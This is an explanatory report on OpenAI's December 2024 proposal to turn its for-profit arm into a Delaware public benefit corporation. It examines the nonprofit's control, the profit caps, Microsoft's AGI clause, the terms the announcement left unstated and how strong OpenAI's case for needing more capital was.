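# OpenAI's December 2024 plan to become a public benefit corporation: its terms and stated rationale

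## OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It started in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit company that employed most of the staff and raised money from investors. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The new corporation would run the business, while the charity would hold shares in it and pay for work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October, under which the charity kept the power to appoint the company's board.

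The December 2024 plan would have replaced an arrangement that OpenAI (2024) called "bespoke". OpenAI had built it so that a charity could take investors' money without having to put their interests first.

### The charity

American law lets a charity earn money, pay salaries and own companies. A charity has no owners to whom it could pay profits, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose written in its founding documents. OpenAI, Inc., generally known as the nonprofit, was incorporated as a charity in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation gave it the purpose of paying for others to research, develop and distribute AI technology. A copy of the certificate accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities.

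The certificate also restricts the use of the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit has no stock and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no director, officer or other private person may benefit from its income or assets. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use. Under the bylaws in the same filing, the directors elected and could remove one another, and nobody outside the board had a vote.

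The better-known wording of OpenAI's purpose came later, in the Charter it published in April 2018. This short statement of principles is built around the aim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the plan by law professors, AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and others, points out that the nonprofit's amended certificate of 23 April 2020 carries the same aim. The certificate kept the line about private gain and restated the charitable purpose, to which the law ties the nonprofit's assets, as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

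Read literally, that purpose does not require OpenAI to build AGI. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will try to, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. It promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A charity can easily make that promise, but it would worry a company's investors.

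OpenAI had no such buyers at first and did not expect any. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in "developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A nonprofit lawyer whom the reporters consulted saw nothing improper in the later change. A charity may change its plans as long as it reports the changes on its annual tax returns, which OpenAI did.

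### The company under the charity

OpenAI says donors gave the nonprofit about $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion. The nonprofit could accept gifts and borrow, but it had no stock to sell to investors.

So in March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a partnership of this kind a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money or work and take a share of the profit without managing anything. Here the limited partners were the investors and employees, and the general partner belonged to the charity. From top to bottom, the group looked like this:

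- The nonprofit's board sat at the top. Its directors owed their duty to the charitable purpose.
- The nonprofit wholly owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, and used it to exercise control over everything underneath.
- The business itself came next, and its legal form shifted over the years. OpenAI's *Schedule R (Form 990)* (2022), part of its tax return for 2021, has OpenAI LP under the manager company and a further company, OpenAI LLC, under the partnership. In the later version that appears in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and most investors. The holding company owned the majority of OpenAI Global, LLC, which ran the business, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest.
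- Investors and employees had claims on the profit and no power to choose who ran the company.

This report calls the whole business layer "the for-profit", whatever its name in a given year. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit through a chain of entities. Any money available to distribute would go first to investors and employees, then to the nonprofit.

Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains that OpenAI's investors and employees held profit-sharing interests, which entitled them to a portion of the for-profit's returns up to a fixed limit. A shareholder in a conventional company instead owns a fraction of the company, and the value of that stake rises with the company's value, without a cap.

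Every investor and employee also agreed that the for-profit's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI put this warning in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork, and advised investors to view their contributions "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain (2025), the signatories' second letter, sent that May, quotes the same rule from the later operating agreement, which states that the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". According to ProMarket, a publication on economics and regulation, the for-profit had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its earnings back into research without paying investors anything.

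OpenAI tried to keep decisions about when to make payouts away from the people who stood to gain. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. However, ProMarket notes that directors counted as independent if they had no equity in the for-profit, so other business ties to OpenAI would not have disqualified them.

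OpenAI also had a tax reason to keep control of the partnership. In its tax return for 2021, it listed the steps it had taken to safeguard the nonprofit's exempt status. These included keeping control of the partnership through the general partner and requiring partnership terms that put the charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits for the other participants.

### The caps and the residual claim

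The profit cap limited each investor's return. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each limited partner. For first-round investors it was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI said it expected lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Lawyers and economists would call this a residual claim, a right to whatever remains after prior claims are paid.

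In March 2019, TechCrunch illustrated the 100x cap with the simplest case, a single investor who puts in $10 million and can therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the board decides to distribute profit, the first $10 million repays the investment and the next $990 million goes to the investor as gain. Every dollar after that goes to the nonprofit.

| Total paid out | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
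|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

If a single investor puts in *I* with a cap multiple of *m*, and the company pays out *D* in total, the investor gets the smaller of *D* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit gets the rest. In practice, OpenAI had many investors with different caps, and employees had their own caps. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify the order in which investors from different rounds would be paid.

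As the table shows, the nonprofit's residual claim would have paid it nothing in a merely good outcome and nearly everything in a spectacular one. The claim's value therefore depended on how likely a spectacular outcome was. OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees, which corresponds to an outcome somewhere near the bottom row.

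TechCrunch reported complaints that the capped structure was limited in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have been enough. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collectively receive more than $10 billion before the nonprofit received anything from their stakes. By January 2023, venture capital firms including Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund were investing. Axios' *How a Silicon Valley nonprofit became worth billions* (2023) described the design as offering investors venture-sized returns while still giving OpenAI a "quasi-plausible" claim to the moral high ground that had drawn researchers there.

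Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason for the cap in a 2021 interview, which the first Not For Private Gain letter cites. He said the company had been nervous about the incentive created by unlimited profit, and that with AI systems this powerful, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

### Microsoft and the exception for AGI

Microsoft was by far the largest investor. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, it invested $1 billion in 2019 and a total of more than $13 billion by 2024. In return, it got a capped share of future profit and a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, but no seat on the nonprofit's board.

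Microsoft's licence was unusual in that it excluded AGI. When the two companies announced their partnership in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", a phrase that the software developer Simon Willison highlights in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and at that point Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would end. In May 2023, Altman said in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate* that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Like the caps on profits, the exclusion reserved the largest potential gains for the nonprofit.

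But a contract needs a more precise test for AGI than "most economically valuable work". In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had one. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Willison quotes the report's figure for that total, about $100 billion.

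If the report is right, the board had much less discretion than Altman's testimony suggested. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still fall short if it could not earn enough. The threshold also linked the two halves of the design, since Microsoft would lose the technology only when OpenAI had systems that could pay the early investors in full. That looked distant at the time. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The article also cites a source's claim that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which would have weakened the exception further.

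The $100 billion figure is at least plausible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) drew on Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 that came out in court. In them, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion on roughly $13 billion invested, or about seven times its investment. That target plus the roughly $10 billion that first-round investors could draw is close to the reported threshold. This is only a rough check, because a target in a planning document may differ from a cap in a contract.

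### Who could enforce the purpose

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, said the dismissal had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The consumer group Public Citizen quoted her remark in a letter to California's attorney general.

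Outside the board, the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets, have authority over it. A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the state attorney general does so on the public's behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court placed that responsibility on the attorney general in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), and California's Government Code gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Neither attorney general had the same direct authority over an ordinary company's choice between profit and purpose. They could influence OpenAI's business through the nonprofit, because they could hold its board to the charitable purpose and that board managed the for-profit.

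In September 2024 Altman confirmed that OpenAI was considering changing this structure. By October, after a new funding round, investors valued the for-profit at $157 billion.

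## What the December 2024 announcement proposed and left unsaid

OpenAI published the plan on 27 December 2024 in a blog post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Most of the post is company history. The proposal takes up three numbered paragraphs near the end, which contain nearly all the terms OpenAI officially put forward.

### A plan the board was still evaluating

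The post is inconsistent about how settled the plan was. OpenAI opened by writing that its board "is evaluating" the company's structure, and a few lines later it promised to describe "what specific change we are considering". In the numbered paragraphs it switched to "our plan is", and in the third it wrote without qualification that the new corporation "will run and control" the business. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*, a Bloomberg story from the same day, cautiously reported that the board was evaluating a plan and looked "poised to move forward".

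OpenAI's later statements mostly fit that view. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, was suing to stop the change, and in its answer on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) called the change "a possible restructuring". A month later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told California's attorney general that the board had spent the past year "considering whether and how" to reorganize. But OpenAI referred in the same letter to the "planned structure change" that the board had announced in December.

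OpenAI had a reason to sound tentative in both documents, since one went to a court that Musk was asking to block the change and the other to a regulator reviewing it. But the post does not mention a board vote, and the nonprofit's board had to approve any change to the structure. Most likely the directors had a preferred design but had not yet formally decided to carry it out.

They also had to satisfy regulators. In October 2025 the Delaware Attorney General (2025), Kathy Jennings, said she had begun her review more than a year earlier, which means it started before the December post. According to Business Standard, she told the court hearing Musk's case on 29 December, two days after the announcement, that she was reviewing the proposed changes. OpenAI said in the post that the board was consulting outside legal and financial advisers, but it did not mention either attorney general.

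### What was new

Much of the design had already been in the press for three months. On 13 September Hays (2024), in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change*, reported that Altman had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025. He did not say what would replace it. About two weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) supplied the details from unnamed sources:

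- The core business would become a benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled.
- The nonprofit would keep a minority stake.
- OpenAI was trying to remove the cap on investors' returns.
- Altman would receive equity for the first time.

OpenAI gave both outlets the same statement, which said that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist". That line did not address the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which was the subject of the reports.

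Ten days before the post, board chair Bret Taylor discussed the restructuring on stage at a conference. Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) reports that he accepted a comparison with a corporate board selling part or all of its company. The nonprofit might receive a large upfront payment, a stake in the business, or both. "We haven't figured it all out yet," Taylor said.

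By 27 December OpenAI had chosen shares, named the legal form and the state, and described how it would divide the work between the two organisations. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, called the announcement the first public confirmation of the planned change. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024) treated it as confirming the September report, but OpenAI confirmed only the benefit corporation and the nonprofit's shareholding. It did not say that the nonprofit would hold a minority stake, that the profit caps would be removed or that Altman would receive equity, and it addressed control only indirectly.

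### The terms under OpenAI's three objectives

OpenAI organized the proposal around three objectives for the board. One was to choose the structure "best for the long-term success of the mission". To meet this objective, OpenAI proposed that its for-profit become a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and have "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest".

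Under the plan, investors and employees would hold stock instead of capped claims on profit. OpenAI said this would let it raise capital on conventional terms, like others in the field. The plan would also lower the mission's priority, because the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission first, while a PBC's directors need only balance it with other interests. OpenAI described the balancing requirement in its post but did not mention that the existing rule was stricter.

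OpenAI's post committed to making the mission the new company's public benefit, in the words quoted above. MLex's *OpenAI announces plan to become a for-profit* (2024), a news summary timed at 17:35 GMT on 27 December, repeats the phrase, so OpenAI did not add it later. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published that November, is therefore mistaken about the announcement when it says that OpenAI "had not committed" to doing so.

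Nothing yet bound OpenAI to its public benefit commitment. A PBC's public benefit takes legal effect through its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI had not published a draft. The wording could matter a good deal. In the announcement, OpenAI said its original goal had been to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it had "rephrased" the mission when it took on investors in 2019, but maintained that the new words served the same goal.

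The next objective was to "make the non-profit sustainable". The nonprofit's "significant interest" in the for-profit would become PBC stock, at "a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". OpenAI predicted that this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history and multiply its donors' contributions many times over.

The nonprofit's interest consisted of its residual claim and a capped stake. According to OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general, the nonprofit received the capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the for-profit, at a value based on an independent appraisal. The advisers would now have to value both parts of the interest and the company as a whole. If they valued the interest at *V* and the company's entire stock at *C*, the nonprofit would own *V*/*C* of the shares. OpenAI published neither value. It also did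 not say who would choose the advisers or whether they would value the nonprofit's control.

Finally, OpenAI wanted to "equip each arm to do its part". It said that under the existing structure, the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, and the nonprofit could not "easily do more than control the for-profit". Under the plan, the PBC would run and control OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would hire its own leaders and staff and run "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI gave no budget or starting date for that work.

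### How readers learned that the nonprofit would lose control

OpenAI did not write anywhere in the post that the nonprofit would give up control of the company. It used the word "control" in three places: to describe the structure it built in 2019, to complain that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit, and to say what the PBC would do.

The statement that the PBC would "run and control" the business does little by itself to show whether the nonprofit would keep control, because any operating company runs its own business, even one whose parent chooses its directors. But the surrounding text suggests that the nonprofit would lose control. OpenAI presented control as something that kept the nonprofit from other work, then gave it a new role that included no oversight of the company. OpenAI's account of its history also went straight from the launch of ChatGPT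 in 2022 to its reasoning models in 2024, omitting that the nonprofit's board had used its control to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023.

Most press reports inferred that the nonprofit would lose control of the company. AFP's *OpenAI outlines plans to becoming for-profit company* (2024) described a structure "shifting away from control by a non-profit", and Hays wrote that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role. Reuters reported that the change would remove restrictions that the nonprofit parent had imposed. It quoted Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who said the words "run and control" were the key to the announcement and called the change a critical step for further fundraising. Ghaffary was more reserved, reporting only that the nonprofit currently controlled the business and would hold shares in it.

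Later events supported the majority's view. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a "decision for the nonprofit to retain control", which it would hardly have needed if the December plan had already kept the nonprofit in control. Jennings, whose office had been examining the transaction throughout, later said that the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit "from overseeing the for-profit activities of OpenAI".

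In its April 2025 court filing, OpenAI disputed a common description of the plan. It rejected as false Musk's claim that it intended to "convert" from a nonprofit into a for-profit, saying the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best resourced in history. OpenAI was right that the charity itself would not become a company, but the charity could survive and become rich without keeping any say over how OpenAI developed AI.

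### The terms OpenAI did not state

The table compares the December 2024 plan with the structure it would have replaced. The details of the old structure come mainly from OpenAI's March 2019 announcement and Altman's 2023 Senate testimony.

| | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the business | Limited liability company, originally a limited partnership | Delaware PBC |
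| Who directs the business | The nonprofit's board, through a manager company | The PBC; the nonprofit's voting rights not stated |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first, by contract | Directors balance the mission with other interests |
| What investors and employees hold | Capped claims on profit | Ordinary shares; treatment of existing caps not stated |
| What the nonprofit holds | A capped stake and the residual claim | Shares at an independently assessed value; number not stated |
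| The nonprofit's main work | Governing the for-profit | Charity in fields such as health care, education and science |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not stated |
| Independence of the board | Majority independent; only a minority may hold financial stakes | Not stated for the PBC |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it | Part of the Charter, which binds the for-profit | Not stated |
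| Timetable | Not applicable | Not stated |

The most conspicuous omission was the size of the nonprofit's stake. Press reports in January 2025 put it at about $30 billion, but Fortune (2025) reported that Taylor still declined to give a figure on 5 May. Even a known figure would not have established how much power the nonprofit would have, because a corporation can issue shares with different voting rights. If each share carried one vote, a minority stake would give the nonprofit a minority of the votes, but special voting rights can let a minority shareholder outvote everyone else.

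OpenAI had apparently not settled this question in December. The campaigners' May 2025 letter (Not For Private Gain, 2025) cites a February *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. The newspaper suggested that the motive might be to fend off an unsolicited takeover. Even a majority of the votes would have given the nonprofit less control than it already had. As the letter explains, Delaware law lets shareholders elect directors and approve or reject fundamental transactions, but not manage the company day to day.

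The phrase "ordinary shares" implied that OpenAI would remove its profit caps, and Reuters had reported in October that the company's latest funding round depended on their removal. But OpenAI did not mention removing them or explain how it would exchange capped claims for uncapped stock. The exchange rate would affect the nonprofit, which was entitled to everything above the caps. As an ordinary shareholder, it would instead own the same fraction of the company however large the profits. OpenAI first said plainly in May 2025 that it was replacing the capped-profit structure with one in which "everyone has stock".

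The post defines AGI in a footnote and states the mission several times, but does not specify who would own or govern the technology. Altman had told the Senate 19 months earlier that this was a matter for the nonprofit. Under the new plan, AGI would presumably have belonged to the company that built it, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued. The letter also cites a *Financial Times* report from early December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed dropping the clause excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence.

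Near the end of the post, OpenAI wrote that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". This may bear on the existing arrangement, which depended on a single event, the board's decision that OpenAI had reached AGI. If progress is continuous, it is harder to say when such an event has happened, or why control of the technology should change at that point. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion. Hays read the remark as allowing for further structural changes, and expected both the AGI exception and the limits on returns to change under a more traditional structure.

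The plan also set no rules for who could sit on the PBC's board. Delaware does not require a majority of independent directors, so OpenAI's existing commitment would have lapsed unless the new company adopted it. This mattered because of Altman's position. He had said he held no equity because the nonprofit's board needed a majority of directors without a financial stake. Reports conflicted on whether he would now receive shares, and he denied a rumour that his stake would be 7%. As Axios noted, he also had a role on both sides of the coming negotiation, as a director of the nonprofit and the presumed chief executive of the company leaving its control.

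The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it would not automatically have carried over to the PBC either. The for-profit's obligation to the Charter came from its operating agreement, and the PBC would have a new founding document. Naming the mission as the public benefit would not have been enough, because the promise is one of the principles for carrying out the mission and is not in the mission statement. In 2019 OpenAI had described the promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

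OpenAI gave no completion date in the post, which refers only to "as we enter 2025". The company also did not mention that investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if it had not changed its structure within two years.

The original plan lasted a little over four months. On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the planned PBC. The October 2025 recapitalization replaced the plan. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the new company and held a stake worth about $130 billion.

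## The argument that OpenAI needed more capital

OpenAI's main reason for the December 2024 plan was that it needed more capital. It made this case through the company history that fills most of the announcement, in which the cost of its mission repeatedly outgrows its funding. OpenAI wrote that in its early days it thought progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. That approach suited a lab funded by donors, who gave $137 million in cash. By 2019 OpenAI believed that the most advanced AI would need ever more computing power, and it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, some 73 times what donors had given in cash. So it took on investors. A year later, to raise more, it needed to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, so it built its first product.

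By the end of 2024, major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which OpenAI said showed "what it will really take" to continue. It said that it again needed to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

A fuller version of the case is stronger than the one OpenAI published. A few organisations will build the most powerful AI systems, and their leaders will decide how carefully to test the systems, when to release them and who benefits. A charity has far more influence over those decisions if it has a leading developer of its own, but that developer has to keep up with very rich rivals. If the legal structure that protects the charitable purpose also keeps investors away, OpenAI falls behind, and the nonprofit ends up in full control of a company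 that no longer matters. On this view, OpenAI would do more good as a leading developer with a looser duty to its mission than as a lagging one with a strict duty.

The argument needs five premises:

1. The mission requires OpenAI to build AI at the frontier.
2. Building at the frontier takes far more capital than OpenAI had raised.
3. Investors will not supply that capital without conventional equity.
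4. Nonprofit control deters investors, as the profit caps do.
5. The mission gains more from the extra capital than it loses from the change in structure.

OpenAI could have removed the caps and issued ordinary shares while leaving the nonprofit in charge. The case for the December 2024 plan in particular therefore depends on the claim about nonprofit control, and OpenAI offered hardly any evidence for that claim in the post.

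### Whether OpenAI has to lead

In its Charter, OpenAI allows that someone else may build AGI, and promises to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close first. The wording quoted in the post is almost as flexible. OpenAI had planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", which leaves room for other routes.

OpenAI also said its own progress was partly responsible for the lively competition in AI, including other organisations' work on safety. That is some evidence that leading the field has served the mission. It also weakens the case for staying ahead regardless of the consequences, because OpenAI's lead matters less if several capable developers now take safety seriously.

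An older worry is that trying to stay ahead in AI speeds everyone up. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 about a 2018 staff meeting, held when Musk was leaving the board and wanted to pursue AGI faster elsewhere. Local News Matters reports that Achiam told Musk a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition". Achiam remains a firm supporter of OpenAI and its leaders, and he was objecting to Musk's plans, not OpenAI's. But his objection applies to any developer that raises money to keep pace with its rivals.

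OpenAI can answer that the Charter's promise covers only a project that shares its values. If no such project is near AGI and OpenAI falls behind, it would leave AGI development to companies that no charity oversees. This is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about particular rivals, and OpenAI did not compare itself with any of them in the post.

### How much capital, and from whom

Microsoft alone had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024. OpenAI had therefore already raised more than it once expected AGI to cost, even with caps on investor returns and the nonprofit in control. Its argument for needing more capital depended on that cost having risen since 2019.

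There is strong evidence that OpenAI needed more capital. In January 2025, less than a month after the post, it announced Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build data centres and energy infrastructure, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To A For-Profit Company*. OpenAI's newer reasoning models also use more computing power to answer questions, in addition to the power needed for training. OpenAI still needed capital in June 2026, when O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company was losing more money than it made. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told O'Brien that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it required.

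However, rivals' budgets only show what it costs to keep up with them. Building AGI safely might take less money and more time. A company can also use expensive infrastructure without selling shares to pay for all of it. Stargate, for example, was a joint venture, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that his company's support for OpenAI had involved "significant capital outlay beyond the specific $13 billion" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

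But relying on one partner for capital can give that partner influence over the company. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's intellectual property and allowed it to place 20 of its engineers in OpenAI's operations. Nadella acknowledged that this would have made one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee. If OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to many investors, it would depend less on any one of them. This is probably the best mission-based argument for conventional equity, and Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, came close to making it in court. He testified that the new company "can attract a broad range of investment", and that this lowers the risk to OpenAI's mission.

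### What "structural bespokeness" covered

OpenAI's phrase covered several features of the old structure that investors might dislike. A profit cap limits investors' gains if the company does very well. Even without a cap, a claim on profits inside a chain of private entities is harder to value and sell than a share. Investors might also object to a rule that puts the mission ahead of profit, or to a charity choosing who runs the business.

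OpenAI's legal structure was complicated. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* found at least 11 Delaware companies registered to OpenAI. Authors suing it over copyright called the group "a tangled thicket of interlocking entities". Altman said in May 2025 that a PBC would be easier to understand. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that he also said more capital would help with mergers, acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do".

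OpenAI could simplify its legal form without changing the nonprofit's control. The October 2025 recapitalization supports this, because it changed most of these features but left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's board.

| | Structure in 2024 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 recapitalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped, by implication | Uncapped |
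| What investors hold | Claims on profit | Ordinary shares | Shares |
| Duty of those running the business | Mission before profit | Balance mission and returns | Generally balance mission and returns |
| Who appoints the company's board | The nonprofit | Not stated; presumably shareholders | The nonprofit |

OpenAI also complained more specifically that its board could not "directly consider" investors' interests. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, so they can consider investors' interests only as a means to that purpose, for example because OpenAI will need investors again or because a broken promise would drive away staff and partners.

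Suppose delaying a model for six months of safety tests would cost investors $5 billion. The nonprofit's board must decide whether the delay helps the mission, and it can consider the effect on future fundraising, but it cannot count the investors' loss as a reason in itself. The law requires a PBC's directors to weigh that loss against the public benefit.

OpenAI described the old structure accurately, but it had chosen that structure deliberately, and in 2019 it warned every investor that the mission came first. The restriction is a defect only if the capital it deters would help the mission more than the restriction protects it. OpenAI did not argue this in the post.

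OpenAI also did not have to end nonprofit control to fix the problem. When it reversed course in May 2025, Taylor said the planned PBC would have "to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". The nonprofit would still choose the PBC's directors.

### Whether the caps deterred investors

Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Engadget that it "seems rich" to blame a lack of investors on a cap of 100 times their investment, which he called an exceptional return. Musk testified that a cap so high meant OpenAI was really a for-profit, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

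That is convincing for the first investors, who got the 100x cap when the company was small. It is less convincing for those who joined in October 2024, when the for-profit was worth $157 billion. Leaving aside dilution from later share sales, an investor who buys in at a valuation *V* with a cap of *m* times the investment reaches the cap once the company is worth about *m* × *V*. For the October 2024 investors, different caps would have given these thresholds:

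| Cap on returns | Company value at which the cap starts to bind |
|---|---|
| 100 times the investment | $15.7 trillion |
| 20 times | $3.1 trillion |
| 7 times | $1.1 trillion |

OpenAI did not publish the caps for its October 2024 round, but it had expected multiples to fall over time. Microsoft's $92 billion target was about seven times its investment. An investor who joined in that round with a similar cap could have come close to reaching it within a few years. By December 2026, OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

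OpenAI had already loosened the caps, however. Engadget cites a 2023 report that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Microsoft's January 2023 memo to its board, which became public at the trial, gives the same increase on top of an adjustment for inflation. Without that adjustment, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would grow to $110 billion after one increase, $159 billion after three and $191 billion after four. A cap that rises this fast works more like a limit on the annual rate of return, because an investor gets closer to it only if the value of the stake grows by more than 20% a year.

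These increases would come at the nonprofit's expense, because they delay payments on its residual claim. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement the for-profit would have to pay out $275 billion before those payments began. If all the caps rose by 20% a year, that threshold would pass $570 billion after four increases.

Investors in the October 2024 round still wanted the caps removed. Even generous caps may be a real obstacle for people buying in at a high valuation, or investors may have asked for their removal because they expected OpenAI to agree. Either way, the request is evidence about the caps, which OpenAI could deal with without ending the nonprofit's control.

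### The conditions investors attached to their money

The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 wrote their demand for a new structure into the terms. According to Engadget, OpenAI had two years to free the for-profit from the nonprofit's control, or the investment would become debt. The investors would then have been entitled to repayment, ahead of shareholders, from OpenAI, which was already losing money.

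SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, added a similar condition in 2025. It agreed to invest $30 billion but could take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. PYMNTS reported that roughly $19 billion in total funding depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025 and giving investors traditional equity. Otherwise, some of the money would have become debt and OpenAI would have lost some of it. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* also says Taylor testified that the restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. The article misdates Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI, so it deserves some caution, but its account of Taylor's testimony agrees with other outlets' reports of the funding terms.

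These contracts show that large investors cared enough about the structure to demand a remedy if it stayed the same. That is better evidence than OpenAI's general statement about what investors need, but it does not prove that they would have refused to invest otherwise.

OpenAI's leaders already wanted to move away from nonprofit control when they agreed to the terms of the October 2024 funding round. Altman had told staff in September that OpenAI would do so, and the investors may just have been holding him to a plan they had heard about. They also paid while the nonprofit was still in control and gave OpenAI two years to change, which suggests they could accept the old structure for some time.

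The condition also created part of the need that OpenAI later described. In October 2024, OpenAI accepted the risk of a large debt if it did not restructure, in exchange for an investment worth about 4% of its valuation. By December, it could truthfully have said that it had to restructure to avoid that debt, but its promise to investors is not evidence that its mission required the promise.

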